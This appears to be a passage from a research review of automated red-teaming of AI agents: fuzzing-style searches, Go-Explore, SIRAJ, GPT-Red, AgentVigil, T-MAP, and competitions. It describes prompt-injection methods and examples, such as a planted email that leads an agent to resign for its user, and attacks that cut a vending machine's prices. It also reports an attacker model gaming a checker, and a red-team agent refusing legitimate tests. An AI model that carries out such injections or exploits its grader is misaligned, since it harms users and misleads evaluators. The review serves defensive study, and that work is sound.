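Coverage could still help guide the search, even if it is a poor score. The evidence from ordinary software is mixed. *Fuzzing with Agents?* compared coverage-guided mutation with random sampling from the same input generators. Guidance helped significantly with every human-written generator. With generators written by AI agents, it raised branch coverage by at most 2% on average, and the gain was not significant on any program. Presumably those generators already produced such sensible inputs that the feedback could add little. This fits AgentFuzz, which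 found most of its flaws from a language model's first requests alone.

### Go-Explore

Long chains pose a problem that none of these measures solves by itself. A search that gets three steps along a promising path and then fails has to start again from the beginning. Go-Explore is an algorithm that avoids this by saving its progress. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, developed it for video games in which a player must do many things right before scoring any points. It keeps an archive of the states it has reached and repeats four steps:

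1. Choose a state from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to that state.
3. Explore from there, for example by taking random actions.
4. Add any new kind of state to the archive.

Suppose an attack takes four calls, and the agent has a 50% chance of making the right call at each step. A search that starts over after every mistake needs 30 calls on average to complete the chain. A search that can return to its last good state needs 8. For a chain of eight calls, the averages are 510 and 16. This assumes that the search can recognise a good state.

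Ecoffet and colleagues group similar states into cells and keep one state per cell, so the grouping rule serves as the state signature. For Atari games, they shrank the screen image until similar scenes looked identical. With this rule, they scored 43,791 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a notoriously hard game on which the previous record for an algorithm was 11,618. When they instead defined cells by the level, the room, the character's position and the keys it held, the score rose to more than 1.7 million. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) uses a language model to choose which state to return to and to decide whether a new state is interesting enough to keep.

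A game simulator can easily save and reload a state, but returning an agent to an earlier state requires the tester to restore the conversation, the files and any running programs. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time to copy a live session from 86.5 seconds to about one second, using copies that share memory until one of them changes it. At that speed, a thousand returns would take about 17 minutes instead of a day. The measurements were on chip-design software, but a similar saving would help a security search that constantly returns to saved states. Restoring an agent's files would not reverse its actions on outside services, such as sending an email.

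A chain found this way may also be less reliable than it looks. In the four-call example, the search soon completes the chain because it can retry each step, but an attacker who gets one attempt from a clean start would succeed only 6% of the time. Ecoffet and colleagues solved a similar problem in their games by using the action sequences they had found to train a player that could cope with some randomness.

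### Go-Explore on a tool-using agent

Bhatt and colleagues adapted Go-Explore to look for indirect prompt injection. Their agent had tools for files, shell commands, email, web pages and HTTP requests, and some of the files contained planted instructions. The search varied the user's messages to find ones that would lead the agent to read and obey a planted instruction. At each step it restored a saved state, tried 12 variations and kept those that led to a new state.

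Bhatt and colleagues did 28 runs of 20 to 180 seconds each, using a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model. The results are therefore better evidence of how such a search behaves than of how well current models resist it. The choice of model clearly makes a big difference. They mention finding 132 to 144 attacks on gpt-oss-20b, which they left out of the study, whereas the 28 runs on GPT-4o-mini yielded fewer than 20.

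### Refusals and state signatures

The simpler of the two state signatures recorded only the names of the tools the agent had called. A refusal involves no tool calls, so this signature could not distinguish a refused request to delete a file from a refused request to send data to a stranger. Bhatt and colleagues found that 96% of the attack attempts fell into the same cell. The search treated them all as repeats of one state, so nothing marked any of them as worth building on.

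The full signature added the tools' arguments and outputs and the last three messages. This separates the refusals, but it may also count every rewording of a refused request as new. Neither signature records whether the agent came close to complying, so the search gets no feedback on partial progress, like a fuzzer that has to guess a four-byte value with no signal when the first byte is right.

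Bhatt and colleagues compared the signatures in 90-second runs with five random seeds. (A random seed is the number that sets a program's random choices, and has nothing to do with the seeds in a fuzzer's corpus.) The table shows the number of findings:

| Random seed | Tool names only | Full signature |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
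| Mean | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The full signature has the higher mean only because of seed 42. Without it, both signatures average exactly 1.75. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the seed matters more than the signature, and that comparisons based on a single seed are unreliable. They suggest that averages stabilize after three or four seeds, but note that they checked only one ordering of the seeds. Their estimate seems optimistic, because with this much variation, reliably detecting a difference of 2.8 findings would take roughly 45 seeds per signature.

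Some of the variation between seeds would probably also appear between runs with the same seed, so "seed variance" may be the wrong name for it. In another experiment, three 60-second runs with the same strategy and seed produced 7, 0 and 0 findings. The seed controls the search's random choices, but GPT-4o-mini's output is also partly random.

This is a serious problem for the rest of the study because nearly all its other comparisons use only seed 42, the one seed where the two signatures gave very different results.

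### Bonus points for promising behaviour

Bhatt and colleagues also tried reward shaping, which gives the search extra points for behaviour expected to lead to an attack. A new state earned 10 points, each triggered check earned 5 and a verified attack earned 100, with further bonuses for severity and for accessing a secret. In runs with the full signature, adding the bonuses reduced the findings from 16 to 1 and the tool calls from 84 to 7. A separate test of the bonuses alone produced 18 findings, none of which was a verified attack.

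The study concludes that reward shaping is harmful. A plausible explanation is that the shaping bonuses led the search to set off more false alarms. None of these runs produced a verified attack, so the search never received the 100-point bonus. It could still collect points for triggering checks, and most findings in the study were false alarms.

But the fall from 16 findings to 1 is weak evidence, because a result of 1 is not unusual. The full signature without any bonuses found 0, 1, 4 and 2 on the other four seeds.

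The same goes for the claim that the improvements interfere with each other. A 90-second run that combined the full signature, the bonuses and a set of targeted requests made no tool calls. But a 180-second run of an "enhanced" agent, which Bhatt and colleagues describe as fully optimised, found five attacks, more than all but one of the other runs.

### The verified attacks

Bhatt and colleagues count 13 verified attacks. Six came from a single run with the simple signature, five from the enhanced agent, and two from a group of three agents with different strategies. Their full table of runs lists 17, because the 13 leave out one attack from a run with targeted requests and three from the group of agents that shared a seed.

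They estimate that 70% to 90% of findings were false. The 18 runs for which the table gives both findings and verified attacks had 123 findings and 17 verified attacks in total, so 86% of the findings were unverified. Ranking searches by their number of findings would mostly rank them by how often they raised false alarms. For instance, the bonus-only run would come second among those 18, with 18 findings and no verified attacks.

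An attack counted as verified only if a tool's output contained a suspicious instruction, the agent carried out a dangerous operation immediately afterwards, and the operation succeeded. This filter is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the planted instruction caused the action. Some of the search's own requests were to delete files or run commands, so the agent may have been obeying the user. The rule can also miss real attacks in which the agent does something harmless between reading the instruction and acting on it.

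Bhatt and colleagues recommend the simple signature because it found all six attacks in their comparison of signatures. However, those six came from one 150-second run with a guardrail (a filter that blocks suspicious text), while the listed runs with the full signature lasted 90 seconds and used no guardrail. The difference could come from the signature, the extra time, the guardrail or chance.

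### Where the attack types level off

In a final experiment, separate from the 28 runs, Bhatt and colleagues ran up to 100 agents for 60 seconds each, all with different seeds. The number of attack types reached four at about 20 agents and stayed there, while the number of attacks kept rising, to 54 with 100 agents. They conclude that 20 agents are enough to discover the types and that additional agents only find more examples.

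The total was only 10 attacks with 50 agents, so most of the 54 appeared when the number of agents doubled to 100.

The ceiling of four attack types may have little to do with what the agent could be made to do. The study names only five types, so the curve could have risen by at most one more. The planted files were also prepared in advance, so the search could find only the kinds of harm specified in their instructions. Even a hundred agents will tend to miss the same things if they share the same tools, files and basic strategy.

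Bhatt and colleagues argue that using several strategies helps. Their group of three agents with different strategies found two types of attack, while the enhanced agent found five attacks of a single type. But one agent in the group found both types, and the other two found no attacks. The three agents that shared a strategy and a seed also found two types.

With the guardrail on, the large experiment produced only attacks in which the agent wrote something it shouldn't have, and the total stopped at 27. Bhatt and colleagues say the guardrail blocked the other types. But the guardrail was also on during the run that produced six verified attacks, four of which involved shell commands or remote code execution.

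## Experiments in which a model writes the attacks

In Bhatt and colleagues' search, refused requests looked much alike, so a refusal gave almost no information about what to try next. A language model can read the refusal, guess what caused it and write a different request. Systems that rely on this ability differ in how much search they add. Some only have the model revise its last attempt, while others keep a corpus or an archive, as fuzzers do.

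### Revising a refused attack

*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system that needs only a description of an agent's tools and the ability to run the agent. The tester picks a category of harm, such as leaking private information. GPT-5 lists six specific outcomes in that category, such as leaking a password, and writes five test cases for each. A test case contains the user's request, any emails or files the agent will find, and the sequence of tool calls that should lead to the harm. GPT-5 sees its earlier cases for the same outcome and has to make the next one different. The harm comes from planted content in about half of the cases and from the user's request in the rest.

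These test cases are the seeds. If the agent refuses one, an attacker model gets three attempts to rewrite it, reading the traces of earlier attempts before each new one. Each rewrite must keep the same harm and planned tool calls. A judge model decides whether the attack worked. It agreed with human labels on 94 of 100 runs.

Zhou and colleagues tested 16 simulated agents with 123 tools between them. The table shows the share of refused seeds that the attacker turned into successful attacks, for agents built on three different models:

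| Attacker | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, three independent attempts | 34% | 46% | 38% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1, sees its earlier attempts | 38% | 47% | 50% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1, also sees the traces | 46% | 52% | 56% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B, also sees the traces | 26% | 26% | 37% | 29% |

Feedback added 12 points, about half of them from the traces. Replacing DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen3-8B, which has about 1% as many parameters, led to a drop of 22 points. The attacker's ability mattered more than the feedback here, although the difference would presumably have been smaller between two models closer in size.

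The overall success rates imply that the agents carried out between 50% and 67% of the seeds as GPT-5 first wrote them, so those seeds didn't need an attacker. Similarly, AgentFuzz found most of its flaws with a language model's first requests.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate the large one, DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation. They told DeepSeek-R1 to organise its reasoning under four headings: what the test case requires, why earlier attempts failed, which strategy to use and how to apply it. They then trained Qwen3-8B on short summaries of this reasoning from 1,950 successful attacks, and finished with reinforcement learning. Across five agent set-ups, Qwen3-8B's average success rate rose from 25% to 51%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 45% without the headings and 51% with them.

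Most of the improvement came from imitation, since the small model had already reached 48% before reinforcement learning. It still did worse than DeepSeek-R1 against agents whose tools it had never seen in training.

### OpenAI's trained attacker

OpenAI has put far more computing power into training an attacker model. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the model learned to plant instructions for the agent built into Atlas, the company's web browser. The attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns its full trace, including reasoning that outside users can't see. The attacker revises the draft several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because a harmful task can take many steps, and it may be clear only at the end whether the attack worked.

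In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email that tells the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and resigns on the user's behalf. OpenAI says the attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies OpenAI's human testers had not. The post gives no success rates, so readers cannot tell how often such long attacks worked.

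Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, supplied more detail seven months later. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI gave it about as much training compute as the reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models. It learned through self-play, in which the attacker and the agents it attacks train at the same time. One round works like this:

1. Choose a task, an agent, and a place where an outsider could plant text, such as a search result or an email.
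2. Give the attacker a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
3. Let the attacker draft an attack, test it on the agent and revise it.
4. Reject the final attack if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something an outsider couldn't control.
5. Run the agent on the final attack. The attacker earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the agent earns one for resisting it and completing the user's task.
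6. Update both models.

In a smaller experiment with an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues compared revising an attack repeatedly with making independent attempts. Revision succeeded on more test cases for the same number of runs of the target, and its advantage grew with more runs.

Attackers trained against a single agent often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Wallace and colleagues then trained an attacker against nine different agents and replayed each successful attack on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each agent's particular weaknesses.

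OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports a test on scenarios from an earlier public competition. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did considerably better when it could test and revise, and GPT-Red did better still, so both the revision loop and GPT-Red's training contributed to the 84%.

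Each scenario specified the goal and the location of the planted text in advance, so this test measures how well an attacker writes text for a given goal and location. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red did not cover.

GPT-Red also attacked an agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It achieved all three of its goals against the live agent: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

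### AgentVigil's corpus

*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) is much more like a fuzzer. Its seeds are templates for planted text, with gaps for the user's task and the attacker's goal, so it can try one seed on many tasks. The researchers collected the first templates from published research, online sources and their own experience. AgentVigil repeatedly picks a seed, has a small language model rewrite it, tries the result on a sample of tasks and adds it to the corpus. The model may shorten, expand or rephrase the seed, combine it with another, or write a similar one.

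The only feedback from each run is whether the attack succeeded. To get a more useful signal, AgentVigil scores each seed by its success rate plus a bonus for tasks that no earlier seed had broken. It then selects the seed with the highest value of

score + c √(ln(N + 1)/n)

where n is the number of visits to that seed, N is the total number of visits, and c sets how strongly the search favours neglected seeds. (The full formula also has a small constant to prevent division by zero.) Suppose c is 0.5 and there have been 50 visits. A seed that scores 0.6 after 20 visits gets 0.82, while a seed that scores 0.4 after two visits gets 1.10, so the search tries the weaker but less explored one.

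Wang and colleagues call this Monte Carlo tree search, but it is simpler than the method of that name best known from game-playing programs. The tree records which seed each new one came from, and every new seed adds one to the visit count of each of its ancestors. AgentVigil then compares all the seeds in one list instead of moving down the tree.

They tested it on AgentDojo, with o3-mini as the agent's model, and on VWA-adv, a collection of attacks on web-shopping and similar agents, with GPT-4o. The percentages are the share of tasks broken:

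| Attacks | AgentDojo | VWA-adv |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten attacks from the benchmark | 38% | 36% |
| AgentVigil's starting corpus | 63% | 54% |
| After the search | 71% | 70% |

The starting corpus accounts for 25 of the 33 points that AgentVigil gained over the benchmark's own attacks on AgentDojo, and 18 of 34 on VWA-adv. Collecting good templates by hand therefore contributed at least as much as the search, though the search was short, with 30 new seeds on AgentDojo and 100 on VWA-adv.

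The search may have contributed even less than the table suggests. A task counts as broken if any of several prompts works on it, so the percentage can only rise with more attempts. Running the original templates again might have broken a few more tasks by chance, but Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison. On VWA-adv, the five best seeds together broke 60% of the tasks instead of 70%.

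AgentVigil's ablations are better evidence that the search has an effect. Its results improved much more slowly when it chose seeds at random, and they stopped improving after about four rounds when it started from the benchmark's handwritten attacks.

The search also produced attacks tailored to one target. Wang and colleagues took the five best seeds from the search against o3-mini and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with new tasks. The seeds worked on 4% of the tasks, compared with 8% for the benchmark's handwritten attacks. When the researchers gave the o3-mini agent a defence that repeats the user's instructions after each tool call, the evolved attacks worked on 12% of tasks and the handwritten ones on 21%. A search against the defended agent might have found much more effective attacks.

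### T-MAP's archive

*T-MAP* (2026) describes the most elaborate search of the four. The attacker is the user, who tries to get an agent to do something harmful with its tools. Using an approach called MAP-Elites, the system keeps an archive of 64 cells, one for each combination of eight kinds of harm and eight styles of attack, and stores the best prompt found so far in each. The archive resembles Go-Explore's, except that its cells describe the attack the search was trying to write rather than the state it reached.

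Each step of the search works as follows:

1. Choose a successful prompt from one cell, and choose another cell at random to improve.
2. Have a language model compare the two cells' traces and explain why one prompt worked and the other fell short.
3. Have a model write a new prompt for the cell that needs improving. It uses this diagnosis and a graph that records how often each tool has successfully followed another, and why some of those steps failed.
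4. Run the agent, update the graph, and keep the new prompt if it did better than the old one.

A judge assigns each run one of four levels: the agent refused, its tool calls produced errors, it did part of the harm, or it did all of it. The search can therefore build on a prompt that partly worked, which Bhatt and colleagues' search could not do.

The main experiment used GPT-5-mini as the agent's model and five MCP servers, for running code, Slack, Gmail, web browsing and files. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the prompts for every method, so the differences in this table come from the search:

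| Method | Refused | Harm fully carried out | Distinct successful tool sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per cell | 87.8% | 1.9% | 1.2 |
| Repeated independent attempts | 63.1% | 10.0% | 6.0 |
| Revising a prompt using its own trace | 50.3% | 15.6% | 9.2 |
| Adapting successful prompts, without traces | 23.1% | 32.5% | 12.8 |
| Full system | 12.5% | 57.8% | 21.8 |

All methods except the one-attempt baseline generated 300 prompts per server, although the full system also made extra model calls to analyse the traces. Revision, which is roughly what SIRAJ does, improved on independent attempts by fewer than six points. Borrowing from prompts that had worked elsewhere in the archive helped much more.

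The ablations suggest that, of the two kinds of trace feedback, the tool graph mainly helps the attacker ask for steps that the tools can perform, while the diagnosis mainly helps it get past refusals. Without the tool graph, the share of fully successful attacks fell from 58% to 46%, and the share that ended in errors rose from 11% to 20%. Without the diagnosis, success fell to 50% and refusals rose from 12% to 16%.

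*T-MAP* also tests agents with two or three servers at once, where an attack can pass data from one to another. Most methods succeeded less often in this test than on single servers. Of the distinct tool sequences that T-MAP found, 46% crossed between servers, compared with 14% to 23% for the other methods. Of all these experiments, this test comes closest to a search for long tool chains. The servers ran in a sandbox without the permission checks and user confirmations that real deployments often have, so the same attacks would probably succeed less often in practice.

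### How much comes from the search

Search improved results greatly in T-MAP and moderately in SIRAJ, probably because their initial success rates were so different. DeepSeek-R1's independent attempts already succeeded on 39% of SIRAJ's refused seeds, while T-MAP's first prompts almost never worked. SIRAJ's attacker also had only three attempts per seed, which left few earlier results for the search to build on.

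The effect of the search is hard to separate from that of the model. In T-MAP, a language model diagnoses the failures, rewrites the prompts, judges the runs and updates the tool graph, so a weaker model would probably make the search worse as well. None of these studies tested both a weak and a strong attacker model with and without the full search. That comparison would show how much the search and the model depend on each other.

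A capable attacking model can also run its own search. GPT-Red can write and execute code, and in one test it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possible values, a procedure it devised itself. A fuzzer does much the same when it solves a four-byte field one byte at a time, but only after a programmer has split the comparison into single bytes. If attacking models get better at this, elaborate software around them may become less important.

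### Counting different attacks

Each study uses a different criterion for whether two attacks differ. Zhou and colleagues compare the sequences of tool calls in the test cases. Of 30 cases for each agent and category of harm, an average of 28.4 had a unique sequence, compared with 15.6 when GPT-5 wrote all 30 independently, without listing outcomes first. Showing the model its earlier work therefore prevents a lot of repetition.

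Zhou and colleagues also compare SIRAJ's figure of 28.4 with 5.8 for Agent-SafetyBench, an existing set of tests. Most of the gap is due to size, since SIRAJ generated 1,920 cases and Agent-SafetyBench has 429. With a random sample of 429 cases, SIRAJ's figure drops to 6.6. These sequences are only plans. In the successful attacks they checked, the agent completed the whole planned sequence 63.5% of the time.

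The last column of T-MAP's table counts the distinct sequences that the agent carried out in successful attacks. The full system found the most, but it also succeeded most often. Its success rate of 57.8% across 64 cells is about 37 successful prompts, and 59% of them had a distinct sequence. The figure is 62% for adapting prompts without traces and 94% for independent attempts, although independent attempts had only about six successes, and small sets contain fewer repeats. T-MAP's advantage in diversity therefore seems to come from succeeding more often, not from making each success more unusual.

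The ablations provide little evidence about how each component affects diversity, because removing a component changed the number of distinct sequences about as much as repeating the experiment did. The full system found 21.8 distinct sequences in the main experiment and 23.9 in the ablation study, while the two reduced versions found 21.4 and 21.1.

AgentVigil measures coverage as the share of tasks on which its attacks have succeeded. A single template that worked on every task would reach 100% coverage, even though it uses only one attack idea.

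Different sequences of calls can exploit the same weakness. Suppose a planted email persuades an agent to forward a contract to a stranger. In one run the agent looks up the recipient in the address book first, and in another it opens the email twice. Teaching the agent to ignore instructions in emails would stop both. A single sequence can also have more than one cause. An agent may read an email and then send a contract to the wrong person because it obeyed planted text, or because it confused two clients with similar names. These two problems need different fixes.

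Klees and colleagues dealt with this in ordinary software by counting patches instead of crashes. SIRAJ, AgentVigil and T-MAP have no equivalent count, and one would be hard to produce because retraining a model to fix it changes its response to many attacks at once. For example, an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that the rate is below 10% on GPT-5.6, which the company trained on a broad mixture of GPT-Red's attacks.

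### The case for letting a model write the attacks

AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer need the agent's source code, while an attacker model can work with much less. AgentVigil receives only the success or failure of each attack, and GPT-Red compromised the vending-machine agent using a description and a simulation. During training, though, GPT-Red sometimes had access to the target's full traces and often to its word probabilities, which an outsider would rarely have.

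A model can also search for harm that a list of dangerous functions would miss, such as the resignation letter in OpenAI's example. Checking whether such an attack worked is simpler because the tester chooses the attacker's goal in advance and makes sure the user never asked for it. In OpenAI's example, the attack works if the agent sends the letter. AgentDojo checks its attacks this way by inspecting the emails, files and accounts after each run.

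Unlike random byte mutation, this approach should also improve as models do. Zhou and colleagues found that having Qwen3-8B reason before it answered raised its attack success rate from 18% to 26% against GPT-5 and from 23% to 37% against o4-mini. In a test on ten data-theft tasks, ordinary GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones and then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

### Objections

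None of these systems can detect when it has found every attack. SIRAJ stops after three attempts, AgentVigil after ten rounds and T-MAP after a hundred, limits the researchers chose. SIRAJ's success rate against GPT-5 kept rising when Zhou and colleagues allowed more attempts.

Falling success rates don't prove that a model is secure, because they depend on which attacks the tester tries. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attack arrives in the conversation. For indirect injections, Wallace and colleagues kept some of the hardest attacks and some whole types of task out of the model's training. The model resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks in these held-out sets, depending on the set.

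New kinds of attack also keep appearing. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's September disclosure that GPT-Red had found planted instructions that spread like a computer worm. Simulated agents copied the instructions into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them. The success rates published in July did not show that such an attack was possible.

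Attacker models also tend to repeat themselves, as GPT-Red's predecessors did when they trained against a single agent. Varied opponents, an archive and a bonus for newly broken tasks all discourage repetition, but they reward only the kinds of variety that the designer chose to measure. Large collections of human-written attacks have the same problem.

A model asked to write attacks may refuse. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that plans and runs attacks. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the paper on it, said the agent sometimes refused legitimate tests because its model classified the goal as harmful. Dreadnode therefore used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *T-MAP* likewise attributes part of its success to DeepSeek-V3.2's weak safety training, and some of OpenAI's experiments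 used an internal model that the company describes as "helpful-only". This weakens the argument that the method improves as models do, at least for testers outside the big laboratories, because the most capable public models may also be the most likely to refuse.

Dheekonda also said that skilled people still do better than his agent at several things, including finding "novel exploit chains". His team had not formally compared the agent with skilled people.

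The judge can also be wrong. In T-MAP, the same model writes the attacks and grades them. Its grades had a correlation of 0.83 with those of human annotators and between 0.89 and 0.97 with those of three other models, so they were closer to the other models' grades than to people's. A high correlation also doesn't show that the judge separates partial from complete harm correctly, and T-MAP's main result depends on that distinction.

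Errors in the verdict do more damage when the verdict is also the attacker's reward, because the attacker can learn to exploit them. Wallace and colleagues saw this even when a fixed rule decided the verdict. An agent had instructions not to use certain symbols, and the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. The checker counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols and recorded a successful attack.

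False alarms matter more as agents become harder to break. If an agent falls for 1% of attacks and the judge wrongly reports success in 3% of the failed ones, about three-quarters of the reported successes are false. When Wallace and colleagues replayed a set of human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, which a human check found to be a mistake.

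## Competitions and the attack collections they produced

A competition lets many people attack the same agents under the same rules, so it may turn up attacks that a single team's search would miss. The scoring rule must work without anyone reading every entry, and entrants will look for whatever scores well.

### The Kaggle contest

In 2026, the data-science site Kaggle ran a contest on multi-step tool attacks. According to *AI Agent Security (Part 1)*, a blog post by an entrant, the announced hosts were OpenAI, Google and the engineers' association IEEE, and the main prize pool was $240,000. Entrants submitted programs that searched for attacks, and the organisers' software scored the attacks those programs returned.

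The targets were agents built on two open-weight models, one from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and one from Google's Gemma family. The agents had ten tools, for web pages, files, shell commands, email and sending data to a web address. The simulated environment held 19,679 web pages and 8,746 emails, with instructions planted among them. A search program controlled only the user's messages, so it had to find messages that led the agent to the planted text and then to a harmful tool call.

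The environment could save its state and return to it later, as Go-Explore requires, and the entrant thinks the organisers had that kind of search in mind. Saved states helped only during the search, because each submitted attack had to be a list of user messages that worked from a clean start. A program that restored a state reached after three messages and then found an attack with a fourth had to submit all four. According to *Build Attacks, Test Guardrails, Evaluate Agents*, the documentation for the contest's software, the evaluator ignores entrants' traces and scores only its own replay. It replayed each attack on both models, with two guardrails for each.

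*Scoring*, another page of the documentation, lists four checks:

| What the check looks for | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Secret data leaves through a web request | 5 | 16 |
| Web or email content leads to a dangerous action | 5 | 16 |
| The agent overwrites or deletes a protected file | 4 | 8 |
| The agent sends an email the user didn't ask for | 3 | 4 |

The entrant rates the second check at severity 4, which would make it worth 8 points. Each distinct trace adds 2 points. The software divides the total by 200 to get the score, which it caps at 1,000. A leak with a new kind of trace therefore earns 18 points, or 0.09 on the leaderboard. Since the evaluator replays at most 2,000 attacks per entry, an entry made up entirely of such leaks could score no more than 180.

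Two traces count as distinct if their state signatures differ. A signature combines the order of the tools, their effects and their simplified arguments. For a web request, the simplified argument is the domain, so sending the same data to 600 domains gives 600 distinct traces, although a developer might stop them all with one change. Rewording the user's message does not change the signature if the agent takes the same actions.

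### Many short attacks

In June 2026, the same entrant published *AI Agent Security (Part 2)*, an analysis of scores on the public ranking. An entry with 360 working leaks scored 32.4, one with 450 scored 40.5, and the entrant's best, with 626, scored 56.34. Each score is 0.09 times the number of leaks, which the entrant notes is close to true by definition.

Attempts to beat that formula by putting more into each attack failed. The check for leaked data counts once per trace, however often the agent leaks something. When the entrant had each attack send data to eight addresses instead of one, the score was 32.4 rather than 36.0, because the longer attacks took more time to replay and fewer fitted within the limit. Another contestant put eight actions into each of 81 attacks and expected a score of 91.5, but scored zero, apparently because the models stopped before they reached the harmful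 calls. Even if every attack had worked, the score would have been only about 7.

The entrant's best strategy was to repeat one short attack as many times as the time limit allowed. The highest-scoring programs did no searching and returned a prepared list. One version finished with 620 attacks on its list, but with 621 it ran out of time and scored zero.

Many of these leaks may not have been real. The check looked for a few known strings in the outgoing data, so it could trigger even when the agent had never opened the file that held the secret. The leaks are therefore better described as findings than as verified attacks.

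The entrant concludes that the scoring favoured shallow attacks over deep ones. This is probably right, but the tests don't show it directly. A trace with eight similar web requests is long but hardly a chain, because no request uses an earlier one's output. The entrant gives no score for an entry built from attacks in which the agent reads a planted instruction and then acts on it. Under the documented weights, an attack that did this and ended in a leak could trigger two checks and earn 34 points instead of 18. It would earn more points than short attacks in the same replay time if it worked as reliably and took less than 1.9 times as long to replay. The entrant thinks such attacks take several times as long and are harder to make work.

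The final ranking also depended on a second guardrail that entrants couldn't see. The entrant expected the short attacks to do worse against it. The account stops in June, before the entry deadlines of August 9 and September 6, so it covers only the public ranking. The entrant suggested changing the scoring to count every distinct harmful event in a trace and to rank entries by the lower of their two guardrail scores.

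### The Gray Swan contests

The security company Gray Swan has run two much larger contests in which participants submitted attacks directly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, which drew 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3.3%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026) describes the second, which drew 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. The second contest included tool-calling, coding and computer-use agents. To succeed, an attack had to cause harm and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user.

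The two rates are almost the same, but little follows from that, because participants chose which models to attack and how often, and someone whose attack nearly worked may send hundreds of small variations of it. The contests also differed in their models, tasks and definitions of success. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes a more modest use of such contests, valuing them as a way to see how systems hold up when people try to break them.

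The organisers of the first contest turned its successful attacks into a benchmark. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports success rates near 100% across all the agents tested. Many attacks worked on agents other than the original target. If one attack works on almost every agent, 60,000 successes could come from far fewer weaknesses.

Outsiders can't easily check this for the second contest. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that the contest's public release has 41 scenarios and 95 attack texts, about 1% of the number of successes.

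### Security Arena

Security Arena, which ran in March and April 2026, set automated attackers against automated defenders. Its organisers, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), describe the contest in *Adaptive Adversaries*. Participants submitted 21 attackers and 20 defenders, all built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, so the entries differed only in the software around the model.

In each battle, the attacker had up to ten attempts to make the defender break a rule, for instance by approving an expense it should have rejected. The attacker could read its earlier attempts and the replies to them, while the defender started afresh each time. Teams practised on 10 scenarios, and the organisers then ran 18,422 battles on 21 others.

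Attackers won 20% of the battles that Jain and colleagues kept (3,439 of 17,584). Their success rate varied by 26.5 percentage points between defenders and by 23.3 between attackers, which is a wide spread for programs that share a model.

The contest originally recorded 4,277 wins. In 838 of these, the defender had crashed, timed out or otherwise failed to run. Stricter checks reduced the remaining wins to 2,526, and filtering out responses that were probably harmless left 2,328. Almost half of the recorded wins therefore depended on lenient scoring.

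The hidden scenarios also changed the ranking. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, a post by the same organisers, describes one team that fell at least 13 places and another that rose at least 13. The first team's attacker recognised the type of scenario and used attacks made for it. The second team used a general set of techniques and picked among them during the battle.

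Jain and colleagues also ran 945 battles between Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers won 3 on the first attempt and 108 within 15 attempts. In a separate test, attackers won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and none when they couldn't. This is strong evidence that feedback helps attackers, but not that it helps them find tool chains, because the defenders in these tests wrote out their decisions without running any tools.

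### Copies in large collections

Developers use collections of working attacks to retrain models, so that the models learn to resist them. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment in which the larger of two collections gave the weaker defence. The researchers, from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, were developing a system called PIPETTE. They ran two existing attack tools against the small model Qwen3-4B, retrained a copy of the model on each tool's attacks, and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen:

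| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken, out of 560 | 385 | 187 |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks broken by the most successful unseen attack, out of 40 | 19 | 11 |

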